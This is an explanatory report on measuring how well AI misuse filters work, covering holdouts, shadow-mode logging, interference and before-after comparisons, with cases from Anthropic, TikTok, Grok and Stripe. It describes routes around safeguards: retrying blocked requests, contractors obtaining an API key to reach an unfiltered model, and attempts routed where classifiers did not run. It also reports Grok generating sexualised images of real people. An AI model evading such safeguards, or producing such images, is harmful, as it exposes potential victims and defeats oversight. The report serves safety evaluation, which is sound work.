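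Fraudsters also retry declined cards, so Manapat recommends making one random decision for a whole payment session. Retries would be a worse problem for an AI filter. If the filter let through 5% of the requests it would otherwise block, with a separate random decision each time, someone who sent the same request 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer. An AI company would therefore have to make one random decision per person or account.

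Payment companies have another advantage in that cardholders eventually dispute most frauds the model missed (Manapat's example allows 60 days for this), so Stripe can count the 10,000 below the threshold. An AI company gets no such report when its model has helped to write malware. Unless the company finds missed attempts some other way, it can learn from letting through blocked cases how many blocks were correct, but not what share of attempts the filter caught.

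### Random thresholds and random order

A company can leave fewer people exposed by randomly varying how strict the filter is. Suppose it blocks conversations that score above 60 in half of all accounts and above 70 in the other half. If the stricter half has 200 harms and the other half has 300, blocking conversations that score between 60 and 70 prevents about 100 harms in the stricter half. This design cannot show how much harm conversations scoring above 70 would cause, because the filter blocks them for everyone. Similarly, comparing an old filter with a new one shows which is better but doesn't measure the underlying threat.

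A staggered rollout eventually protects everyone. A company could switch on a new filter in one of ten regions each week, in random order. If the four protected regions average two harms each in the fourth week and the other six average 20, efficacy is about 90%. A sudden rise in attempts everywhere would raise both averages without changing the ratio. However, with only ten regions, one unusual region can distort the result, and after the tenth week no unprotected group remains. If incidents rise a year later, data from the rollout can show how well the filter worked at launch, but not whether it has weakened since.

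### Constitutional Classifiers in log-only mode

A filter in log-only operation, also called shadow mode, records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran their new Constitutional Classifiers this way on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of requests. Its first stage, which uses less compute than the second, passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the second stage.

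Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 study of the original classifiers. The gain over the previous generation, which they put at 0.073%, was much smaller, and two intermediate designs were already below 0.04%. The flag rate also includes both real attempts and false alarms. The company used log-only operation to learn how much traffic the system would interrupt, which is useful before launch, but the evidence of the system's strength came from red-team tests.

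A log also doesn't show how people would have reacted to a block. Suppose a filter in log-only mode flags 95% of the conversations that lead to harm. Once it starts blocking, some people rephrase their requests until they get through, and a randomised holdout shows that the filter prevents only 80% of the harm. Users' reactions account for the difference of 15 percentage points. The filter could also prevent more harm than the log suggests, if a single block persuades some people to give up on requests that the filter would have missed.

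Running a filter in log-only mode for everyone is in effect a 100% holdout, unless an older filter is still blocking, in which case the log shows what the new filter would add. A company could also keep last year's filter running in log-only mode after replacing it. If that unchanged filter then flags three times as many conversations, the traffic has changed, although attackers who have learned to avoid the new filter may avoid the old one too.

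These methods work only if the records are kept. The Next Web reported that the setting that turned off Anthropic's filters for its contractors' conversations also turned off logging, so staff had to go back to the raw transcripts.

### How many conversations a rare harm requires

Suppose a harm occurs once in 100,000 unprotected conversations and a filter prevents 90% of cases. A million conversations in each group would produce about ten harms without the filter and one with it. That difference is just enough to show that the filter works, but the 95% interval for its efficacy runs from 22% to 99%.

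A more useful interval would be about 85% to 93%, which means knowing the share of harm that gets through to within a factor of 1.5. The required number of harms in the holdout is

a = (1.96 ÷ ln 1.5)² × (1 + 1 ÷ (r × (1 − E)))

where E is the efficacy and r is the number of protected conversations for each unprotected one. With equal groups, a is 257, which takes about 26 million conversations in each group. With a 1% holdout, r is 99 and a falls to 26. The company then needs only 2.6 million unprotected conversations, although total traffic rises to 260 million. For a company with that much traffic, the small holdout is clearly better, because it causes about 23 harms that the filter would have prevented, compared with 231 for equal groups.

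| Harm rate without the filter | Unprotected conversations | Total traffic with a 1% holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26,000 | 2.6 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.6 million | 260 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 260 million | 26 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 26 billion | 2.6 trillion |

Online payment fraud occurs in roughly one in 1,000 transactions, according to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, so a payment company can get an answer quickly. The traffic required grows in proportion as a harm becomes rarer, but every row of the table still requires about 26 harms in the holdout. A company can accept 26 small frauds in order to measure a safeguard, but no company could accept 26 attacks with biological weapons.

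### Fifteen million TikTok users

Social media companies routinely compare users with and without a new feature, and sometimes that feature is a safeguard. In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content. It kept the old version for 10% of its US users for up to a year, according to a confidential company document first reported by Bloomberg and described in The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*. One of those users was a 16-year-old whose account received thousands of videos about sadness, hopelessness and suicide. He was randomly selected in January 2022 and died by suicide within a month, according to Carville (2026) in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*.

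One death cannot show what the new algorithm would have prevented. Comparing harm in the two groups could have shown its average effect, but the document describes a test of whether the safer feed reduced the time people spent on the app.

TikTok's own review later recommended a control group of less than 1% for seven days. Even a 1% group would have left at least 1.8 million people without the change, which is plenty for measuring app use. If half of users open the app on a given day, a sample of 1.8 million is enough to estimate that share to within about 0.07 percentage points, compared with about 0.03 for a sample of 15 million. A former safety team leader told Bloomberg that TikTok's control group was too large and should have excluded minors. TikTok called the test routine and said it had since refined its methods. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville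 and Mekelburg, 2026) describes a court filing in which the company denied that such tests make the platform less safe for the users involved.

New York's lawsuit also alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users a non-working version of a tool they had switched on to reset their recommendations. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, reports an employee's internal objection that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with the tool's purpose. Placebos solve a statistical problem, since people who switch on a safety tool differ from those who don't, but this one would have deceived users who had asked for protection.

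Even a well-run holdout may not measure the full threat, because other safeguards can still protect the people in it. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) makes this criticism of an experiment on Facebook around the 2020 US election. Meta had introduced 63 emergency measures for all users, which by one estimate cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. If a further measure halved what was left, the experiment would show an efficacy of 50%, although the emergency measures and the further measure together would have removed 62%.

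KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms run holdouts continuously for at least 12 months, publish aggregate results and submit to independent audits. Long tests can detect slow harms that a seven-day test would miss, but they also expose people to any harm for longer. According to KGI, a 2024 Minnesota law instead requires platforms to disclose all product experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects.

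No AI developer appears to have published a randomised holdout of a safeguard against severe harm. In its May 2025 report on safeguards against weapons-related misuse, Anthropic relied on red teaming and automated tests. It exempts some customers from the filters, but only after checking who they are and why they need the exemption, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what ordinary users would do without filters.

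### The case against leaving people unprotected

The obvious objection is that a company should not knowingly withhold protection it believes works. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), two US senators accepted that "testing for effectiveness is common practice", but condemned TikTok for including minors in its tests and focusing on engagement. Testing misuse filters also raises a problem of consent. A patient can consent to a drug trial, but the people at risk from an unprotected AI model are the attackers' potential victims, whom nobody can identify beforehand.

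Defenders of holdouts can reply that a company that never tests whether its filter works may leave everyone with one that doesn't, and that filters also block legitimate users. This is a reasonable defence of testing a new filter of unknown value, but it is much weaker when the company already has good evidence that the filter prevents serious harm.

As a compromise, a company can let suspicious conversations in a random share of accounts continue for a few more messages, record what the users try to do, and then block the conversations before they produce anything dangerous. This measures how many people make serious attempts, but not how many would have succeeded. The method suits threats that require prolonged help. Anthropic expects that non-experts would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to build a weapon, so a few extra messages would probably help them little.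 But Anthropic also acknowledges that a short exchange might sometimes provide much of the help, in which case a late block may be no better than none.

Another compromise is to randomise only borderline cases, as Stripe largely does. The company then withholds protection mainly where it was least sure that a block was right. The results help it set the threshold, but show little about determined attackers whose requests are plainly harmful.

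### From mild harms to severe ones

A company could also run holdouts only for milder harms, such as spam or small frauds, and use the results to judge its other filters. The measured efficacy probably wouldn't carry over to those filters, because people planning a weapon may be more persistent than spammers, and a separate classifier may screen their requests. Anthropic warns that even within one field, how easily a jailbreak works depends on the question, as the 2025 red-team study showed.

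An evaluator can at least test whether the comparison holds among mild harms. Suppose red-team tests find that filters for three kinds of fraud block 99%, 95% and 90% of attempts, and holdouts show that they prevent 97%, 88% and 75% of the harm. The red-team tests overstate every filter's efficacy but rank the filters correctly. If a weapons filter also blocks 99% in a comparable test, its real efficacy may be nearer 97%, provided weapons attackers differ from red teamers in roughly the same way as fraudsters do. Results from three kinds of fraud cannot establish whether weapons attackers meet that condition.

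Changes in the measured efficacy of mild-harm filters are a better guide to the weapons filter than the level of that efficacy. If the efficacy of several mild-harm filters falls in the same week, the likely cause is something they share, such as a software fault or a new universal jailbreak, and the company should test its weapons filter at once. Stable results for the fraud filter are less informative, because attackers could have found a technique that works only on the weapons filter.

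### When blocked attackers reach the unprotected group

All of these estimates assume that what happens in one group does not affect the other. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and determined attackers are likely to cause it. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a model, 100 of them in the holdout, and the filter stops 90% of the rest. All 100 in the holdout succeed, as do 90 of the other 900. Now suppose 270 of the 810 blocked attackers buy access to an unprotected account and succeed there.

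| | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the holdout | 100 | 370 |
| Successes in the protected group | 90 | 90 |
| Estimated successes without a filter | 1,000 | 3,700 |
| Estimated efficacy | 90% | 97% |

The company would conclude that the threat was almost four times its real size and that the filter worked better than it did. If incidents had recently increased, it would blame a growing threat, even though its own experiment had created the gap in protection.

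Interference can also hide part of the threat. If a filter's reputation deters half of all attackers, they stay away from the holdout too, because they can't know who is in it. The company would then estimate 500 successes without a filter instead of 1,000. It would also estimate the filter's efficacy at 90%, although the filter prevents 95% of the harm when deterrence is included.

Keeping the holdout small, short and secret reduces the first problem. The company can also assign accounts that share a device, payment card or employer to the same group, so that a blocked attacker's next account is usually protected too. It can check for remaining interference by holding out 1% of accounts in some randomly chosen regions and 5% in others. If blocked attackers are moving into the holdout, there will be more harms per unprotected account in the 1% regions, because the attackers will be concentrated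 in fewer accounts.

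## Comparing groups that had different safeguards

Companies rarely run randomised holdouts for severe harms, but users often have different safeguards for other reasons. A software error may switch off a filter on one platform, or a company may give trusted customers a less restricted version of a model. An evaluator can compare the harm rates of such groups, as in a holdout. Without random assignment, however, one group may contain far more people who are trying to cause harm. If attackers in both groups are equally capable, then

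harm rate with the safeguard ÷ harm rate without it = (1 − efficacy) × (attempt rate with ÷ attempt rate without)

Random assignment makes the last fraction close to 1. Without it, the fraction depends on why one group lacked the safeguard. If a bug switched off a filter for every account whose number ended in 7, attackers would be about as common in both groups, and the comparison would be almost as useful as a holdout. If the filter is off only for customers the company trusts, attackers are probably much rarer among them, and the comparison can be badly misleading.

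### Eleven months without classifiers

AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use those ratings in training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a gap in protection on the platforms where contractors do this work. In May 2025, according to The Next Web, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on the contractor platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models.

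The cause was a software flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no checks that could have stopped even lower-tier attackers. The vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red teamer.

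To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people had sent in those months for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, leaving 62 from other sources.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations contained information with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

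### How much misuse a clean review leaves possible

If the screen missed nothing and the unread transcripts contained no misuse, the 3/n bound for a test without a breach gives two upper limits:

3 ÷ 133 million ≈ 2.3 per 100 million exchanges

3 ÷ 50,000 = 6 per 100,000 people

The limit for people is safer to use than the limit for exchanges, and less reassuring. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, and thousands of exchanges from one harmless person are weak evidence of what the next person will do. In a population of 10 million users, 6 per 100,000 would be 600 people.

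Both limits rise if the screen missed some misuse. If it caught a share S of harmful cases, each limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × S). The figures below for people assume that each person who misused a model did so only once.

| Share of misuse the screen catches | Limit per 100 million exchanges | Limit per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 | 6 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 12 |
| 10% | 23 | 60 |

Nobody has published the screen's sensitivity, and there are reasons to doubt it was close to 100%. The screen covered what people wrote, so it could have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. It also flagged only about nine transcripts per million exchanges. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of exchanges would have produced over a million flags. A strict threshold made the review manageable, but such thresholds usually miss more real cases.

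Anthropic could use the red-teaming exercises to estimate the screen's sensitivity, because it knows the contractors were asking for harmful content. Suppose its records list 500 red-teaming conversations about biological weapons (an invented number). If all 378 flagged transcripts were among them, the screen caught about 76%. Its sensitivity to real attackers could be lower, since red teamers have no reason to hide their requests from a later review.

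The review also left most of the red-teaming transcripts unread. Staff read 30 of the 378 and found no misuse, but at 95% confidence that result is consistent with as many as 34 concerning transcripts in the whole set. A malicious contractor could well have written some of the other 348, since Anthropic names red teaming as a job that would have given an attacker access. Reading them all would be a small task compared with screening 133 million exchanges.

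### Why the contractors' record says little about the public

Vendors had hired the contractors for other work. The contractors had given their names to an employer, were paid for the conversations and could expect someone to read them. Members of the public can open an account without any of that, so attempts to get help with a weapon are probably more common among them. The contractors presumably also didn't know that the classifiers were off. If the gap had become public while it was still open, people might have applied for the job to use it.

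An evaluator could measure part of this difference by running the same screen on a random sample of ordinary users' conversations from the same months. If the screen flagged ten times as many people per 100,000 as among contractors, after excluding red teaming, a rough limit for the public would be 60 per 100,000 instead of 6. This assumes that the screen works equally well on both groups and that flags are a fair guide to serious attempts.

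The clean review provides even less evidence about how well the classifiers work, because Anthropic found no harm that they would have prevented. Suppose one person in a million would seriously try to build a biological weapon with a model's help. The expected number among 50,000 contractors is then 0.05, with a 95% chance of none. The review would therefore probably have found no harm whether the missing classifiers were excellent or useless.

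A second failure on the same platforms involved people who were more willing to break rules. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. According to The Next Web, the flaw gave access to several models for some weeks. For roughly two of those weeks, that access included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological misuse. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

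These contractors resemble attackers more closely than the other 50,000 do, but there were too few of them to learn much from. If there were five and none sought help with a weapon, the true share among similar people could still be as high as 45%. They may also have had other aims. The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks distillation (training one model on another's answers) was a much greater concern than biological weapons in this case.

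### Coverage and the corrected risk rating

The contractor gap is much better evidence about coverage, the share of harmful attempts that pass through the safeguard at all. The efficacy of the whole system is

system efficacy = coverage × efficacy on the attempts covered

Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attempts it receives, but 1% of attempts take a route where it does not run. The system as a whole then stops 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of attempts. The harm that gets through has almost doubled, from 1% to 2%, yet a red-team test of the filter alone would still give 99%. The 1% is a share of attempts, which can differ from the unprotected route's share of ordinary traffic. If attackers learn about that route, most of their attempts may soon go through it.

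thezvi would take this possibility seriously in any investigation. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would see a good chance that the person had literally gone around them and had not found a jailbreak that works against them. An evaluator who sees a breach should therefore check whether the filter ran before testing whether it can be fooled. A company can also look for gaps in advance by sending a known test request through every platform and type of account and checking that the classifier records it.

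In its previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from its models' potential help with chemical and biological weapons as very low. According to The Next Web, the company now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised the rating for that period to low. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist.

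Anthropic made this correction without finding any misuse. That is reasonable, because a risk rating concerns what could have happened, and eleven months without a catastrophe would be likely under either rating. The company had overestimated its safeguard, although the classifiers may have worked as tested wherever they ran. The size of the correction is hard to judge. thezvi doubts that "low" and "very low" have strict definitions, and without them nobody can convert the change into a number of expected attacks.

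The August report also raised a separate rating from very low to low. This rating covers catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so it should not count as evidence about misuse filters.

### Staged release and the choice of first users

A staged release deliberately creates two groups, people who have the new model and people who are still waiting for it. In a well-known early case, OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the full model, citing the risk of misuse. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

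The record from GPT-2's staged release was useful for spotting early problems but gave only weak evidence about the full model. Each stage changed both the size of the model and how long people had had to find uses for it. People who wanted to misuse GPT-2 might also have waited for a better version. By August 2019, two recent graduates had published their own full-size model, so people without OpenAI's version could get something similar.

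A better comparison seems to be between Fable 5, which the public can use, and the less restricted Mythos 5, which only trusted partners received. Anthropic (2026) describes them as two configurations of the same model, so a difference in basic abilities cannot explain a difference in harm per user.

A difference in harm between the groups can easily come from the users. As an invented example, suppose one Fable 5 user in 1,000 attempts something harmful and the classifiers stop 90% of those attempts, which leaves 10 harms per 100,000 users. Among the trusted partners, one user in 100,000 makes an attempt and nothing stops it, so there is 1 harm per 100,000. If we compared these rates directly, the classifiers would seem to multiply harm by ten.

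This is confounding by access. The company gives the less protected model to people it expects to behave well, so the good behaviour of that group is partly a result of the selection. An evaluator who knew that attempts were 100 times as common among Fable 5 users could correct for it:

efficacy = 1 − 10 ÷ 100 = 90%

If the estimate is 20 times instead of 100, the same calculation gives 50%. If it is five times, the result is minus 100%, which would mean the classifiers had doubled the harm. The comparison is therefore only as accurate as the evaluator's estimate of how many people in each group are trying to cause harm.

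Selection also makes a staged release look safer than the full release will be. If the first users are vetted companies, few incidents in the first month mainly shows that vetted companies behave well. Admitting equally qualified applicants from the waiting list in random order would be a fairer test, although the results would still apply only to applicants who qualify.

By contrast, Anthropic deployed its next model, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. If biological misuse per user were higher on Fable 5.1, a change in those safeguards could not be the reason. An evaluator would look first at the model's abilities, the people using it, and whether attackers had found new ways past the old safeguards.

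### No reported misuse cases on Fable or Mythos, except one

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes misuse cases in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The people involved used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models.

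In discussing the cyber cases, Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce the ability of its Mythos models to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards are one of several possible explanations for the lack of cases.

One is time. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was suspended from 12 June to 1 July. By the end of August, the public had been able to use it for about 65 of the roughly 270 days since the reporting period began in December. Investigators also need time to find an operation. One criminal in the report used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. If a similar operation had begun on Fable 5 in August, investigators might not have found it in time for the report.

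Fable 5 may also have had fewer users than the older models. thezvi refers to its adoption as relatively low, though without giving figures, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Suppose Anthropic had disrupted 40 operations on its older models, and misuse were simply proportional to use. If Fable 5 had 5% as much use as those models while it was available, the expected number of Fable 5 cases would be

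40 × 0.05 × (65 ÷ 274) ≈ 0.5

The chance of no cases would then be about 62%, even if Fable 5's safeguards were no better than those on the older models. If it had 30% as much use, the expected number would be 2.8 and the chance of no cases about 6%. That would be fair evidence that something about Fable 5 or its users was different. But if an operation takes a month to detect, only about 34 of the 65 days count, and the chance rises to about 23%.

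Weaker detection is a less convincing explanation for Fable 5, because Anthropic's self-assessment method works better on larger models. Skilled attackers could still have avoided detection by splitting their work into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic's choice of cases probably doesn't explain the result either, because a serious operation on its newest public model would have been an obvious one to include.

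Access also matters, because an attacker with a stolen key can generally use only the models available to the key's owner. Other attackers may have built their tools around an older model and seen no need to change. The Russian espionage group in the report had automated workflows for tasks from phishing to rebuilding malware that security products had detected. If those workflows already worked on an older Claude model, the group had little reason to risk moving to one with stricter filters.

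The specialised classifiers that Anthropic has described for Fable 5 target cyberattacks and biological weapons. They are not designed to stop propaganda or fake dating apps, but the September report contains no Fable 5 cases of those either. Something else, such as lower use or less time, therefore probably explains at least part of the absence of cases. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and also had no reported cases, which suggests that the choice of users mattered too.

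The distillation case shows that someone with bad intentions could reach these models and that Anthropic could detect at least some misuse of them. Distillation can work with harmless questions, which a weapons classifier should let through. One case is too few to establish a pattern, but it is the kind of misuse we would expect to remain if the classifiers were stopping the rest.

Each explanation would leave different traces in Anthropic's records.

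| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The safeguards worked | Many serious attempts in the Fable 5 block log, some from people who succeeded on older models |
| Fewer users | Similar numbers of cases per million conversations on Fable 5 and older models |
| Less time | Operations that began on Fable 5 in July or August and came to light later |
| Weaker detection | Victims or police reporting Fable 5 cases that Anthropic's own detectors missed |
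| Different users | Fewer attempts of every kind on Fable 5, including kinds the classifiers do not target |

The evidence in the last row would also help an evaluator correct for different users. Epidemiologists use an outcome that a treatment cannot affect, called a negative control, to check whether two groups were comparable in the first place. Suppose an older model has 20 cyber cases and 40 scams per million accounts, and the newer one has 2 cyber cases and 10 scams. Cyber cases are 90% lower. But scams are 75% lower as well, although the new classifiers do nothing about scams. If the newer model attracts only a quarter as many criminals of both kinds, the classifiers' own effect is

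1 − (2 ÷ 20) ÷ (10 ÷ 40) = 60%

The correction fails if scammers and hackers choose their models differently. Hackers may be more eager than scammers to use the most capable model. If so, the classifiers' true effect is larger than 60%.

### Matching and weighting

When the company has records about its users, it can make the groups more alike before comparing them. Suppose some customers have an older filter and others a newer one, and new accounts cause more harm than established ones.

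| | New accounts | Established accounts | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter | 100 harms among 100,000 | 10 harms among 100,000 | 110 harms among 200,000 |
| Newer filter | 10 harms among 20,000 | 9 harms among 180,000 | 19 harms among 200,000 |

Overall, the newer filter appears to prevent 83% of the harm that gets past the older one, but within each type of account, the harm rate is only 50% lower. The rest of the apparent benefit arises because few of the accounts with the newer filter are new.

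Matching removes this difference by pairing each account that has the newer filter with a similar account that has the older one. The evaluator might require both accounts to have the same age, country, payment method and type of work, and then compare harms across the pairs.

Weighting keeps all the accounts but counts some more than others. If p is the share of accounts of a given type that have the newer filter, each account of that type with the older filter gets the weight p ÷ (1 − p). For new accounts, this is 20,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.2, and for established ones it is 1.8. The harms under the older filter become

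100 × 0.2 + 10 × 1.8 = 38

This is the number of harms we would expect if the older filter had protected the same mix of accounts as the newer one. The newer filter let through 19, so it prevented half of the expected harms.

An evaluator should match people across groups using only traits recorded before they got access to the model. The number of blocked requests, for example, depends on the filter as well as the person's intentions. Matching on it would pair a determined attacker who faced a weak filter with a curious user who faced a strict one.

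The records don't show whether a person intends harm, which is the trait that matters most. Two accounts can have the same age, country and payment method even though only one belongs to a criminal. In the example, if criminals were half as common among the newer filter's accounts of each type, that alone would explain the remaining 50%, and the newer filter would be no better than the old one.

Neither method works when one group contains no people comparable to those in the other. Anonymous members of the public never had Mythos 5, so evaluators cannot estimate what the public would do with it by weighting its users. An evaluator could compare organisations that have Mythos 5 with equally qualified organisations that have only Fable 5. That comparison would be fairer, but few people in either group are likely to attempt an attack, so it would mostly measure how much legitimate work the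 classifiers interrupt.

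## Comparing before with after, and just below a threshold with just above

Matching and weighting cannot correct for unrecorded intentions. An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by following the same users before and after their safeguard changes, or by comparing conversations that scored just above and just below a filter's threshold. But in a before-and-after comparison, something else may have changed along with the safeguard, such as the number of attempts or how hard people looked for breaches.

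### Interrupted time series

Comparing average harm before and after a change is misleading if harm was already rising or falling. Suppose a company records 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 incidents in six successive months. It then tightens its filter and records 40, 30 and 20 in the next three. The average falls by 60%, from 75 to 30, although incidents only kept declining at the same rate as before.

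An interrupted time series fits a line to the period before the change, extends it, and compares what happened with what the line predicts. The standard model, which Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain for epidemiologists, has four coefficients:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Y is the harm in period T, and X is 0 before the change at T₀ and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the existing trend, β₂ the immediate jump and β₃ the change in slope. In the example, β₁ is −10 and both β₂ and β₃ are zero, so the estimated effect of the filter is zero.

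Lopez Bernal and colleagues analyze Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Over 59 months, hospitals recorded about 600 to 1,100 admissions a month for acute heart problems. In their model, admissions after the ban were 11% lower than expected from the earlier trend, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the change. That assumption can fail if something else happens at the same time or if the way cases are recorded changes. Italian hospitals had been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, which could have changed how many cases they diagnosed. An AI company that hires more reviewers in the week it launches a filter has the same problem.

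One check is to pretend that the change happened earlier, say six months before the real date, and fit the model only to data from before the real change. A jump at the false date suggests that the series moves for other reasons. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise deciding in advance whether to expect a jump, a new slope or both, because an evaluator who chooses after seeing the data can mistake random variation for an effect.

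### The January 2026 restrictions on Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, so outsiders can count the images it posts there. In late December 2025, many X users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted Grok's images for the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder. They found 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days.

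X limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). About five days later, according to DW, X said it had stopped the account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

The best before-and-after count comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports its first sample, and *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports its second. Two more counts appear in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, and in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026).

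| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, among 20,000 images | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, in a random 20,000 of 4.6 million | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women, among 525,000 | At least 41% |
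| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled, among 50,041 image conversations | 3% |

Only the two AI Forensics figures measure the same thing before and after. The Center for Countering Digital Hate would count a bikini picture of an invented person, but Fontana and colleagues would not, so a fall from 65% to 3% between their figures would partly reflect the change of definition.

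The AI Forensics figures are good evidence that sexualised images became much rarer, but they do not show which restriction was responsible. Two samples are too few to estimate a trend. The second also dates from before or around the day of the editing block, so either X began blocking before it announced the block or something else had already reduced the share of sexualised images.

The paywall could have contributed to the fall by changing who was asking. Verified users made 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. If, before the paywall, 68% of other users' images had shown minimal attire and none of the verified users' had, the overall share would still have been 53%, and the paywall alone could explain the fall. AI Forensics could test this by comparing verified users' images from before and after the paywall. If about half of their images showed minimal attire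 in December too, the change in users cannot explain the fall.

The data from Fontana and colleagues start five weeks after the block, so they cannot measure its effect. They show that some of the abuse continued, with a daily share mostly in the low single digits and one peak above 6%. The average could be an underestimate, because another 1,436 conversations had images that could no longer be retrieved, perhaps because X had removed them. If all of these had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so a few people joining or leaving can noticeably move such a series. An evaluator who treats each case as independent will read too much into these jumps.

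### Difference-in-differences

A second group that did not get the safeguard can show what would have happened without it. In its basic form, difference-in-differences is

effect = (after − before) in the group that changed − (after − before) in the group that did not

Suppose a company puts a new filter on its web app but not on its programming interface (API), and attempts then triple everywhere.

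| | Incidents before | Incidents after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web app, with the new filter | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| API, unchanged | 100 | 300 | +200% |

Incidents on the web app rose by half. If they had tripled, as they did on the API, there would have been 600, so the filter prevented half of them. A company that looked only at the web app might wrongly decide the filter had failed.

The subtraction formula gives a different answer. It yields (300 − 200) − (300 − 100) = −100, which implies that the web app would have had 400 incidents and the filter prevented only a quarter. Subtraction assumes that both groups would have gained the same number of incidents, while the ratio assumes that both would have grown by the same percentage. Incidents are a product of attempts and other factors, so the ratio usually makes more sense:

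efficacy = 1 − (after ÷ before in the changed group) ÷ (after ÷ before in the unchanged group)

If incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the 50% efficacy runs from about 33% to 63%. This efficacy is relative to whatever protection the web app already had.

The key assumption is parallel trends, which means that both groups would have changed alike without the filter. An evaluator can check whether they did so in earlier months. If the web app had about twice as many incidents as the API in each of the previous twelve months, the assumption is plausible. If the API had been catching up all year, some of the filter's apparent benefit comes from that trend. The comparison also fails if blocked attackers move from the web app to the API.

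The AI Forensics percentages already contain a comparison of this kind, with Grok's other images as the unchanged group. For every 100 other images, there were about 113 showing minimal attire in the first sample and at most 11 in the second, a fall of at least 90%. Anything that reduced all image requests equally, such as a general loss of interest in Grok, would not change this ratio, but the end of a fad for undressing people would. To tell how much of the fall came from fewer requests and how much from more refusals, an evaluator would need to know the number of requests and the share that Grok fulfilled, both before and after.

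*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses a related design called synthetic control. It predicts what would have happened without the event from a weighted mix of several groups, rather than one unchanged group, chosen so that the mix closely followed the affected group beforehand. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, a major site for deepfake pornography, shut down. The study followed three other sites for 48 weeks, comparing their deepfake sections with their sections for other kinds of pornography. Deepfake activity did not fall on any of the three sites and in several respects rose above the prediction.

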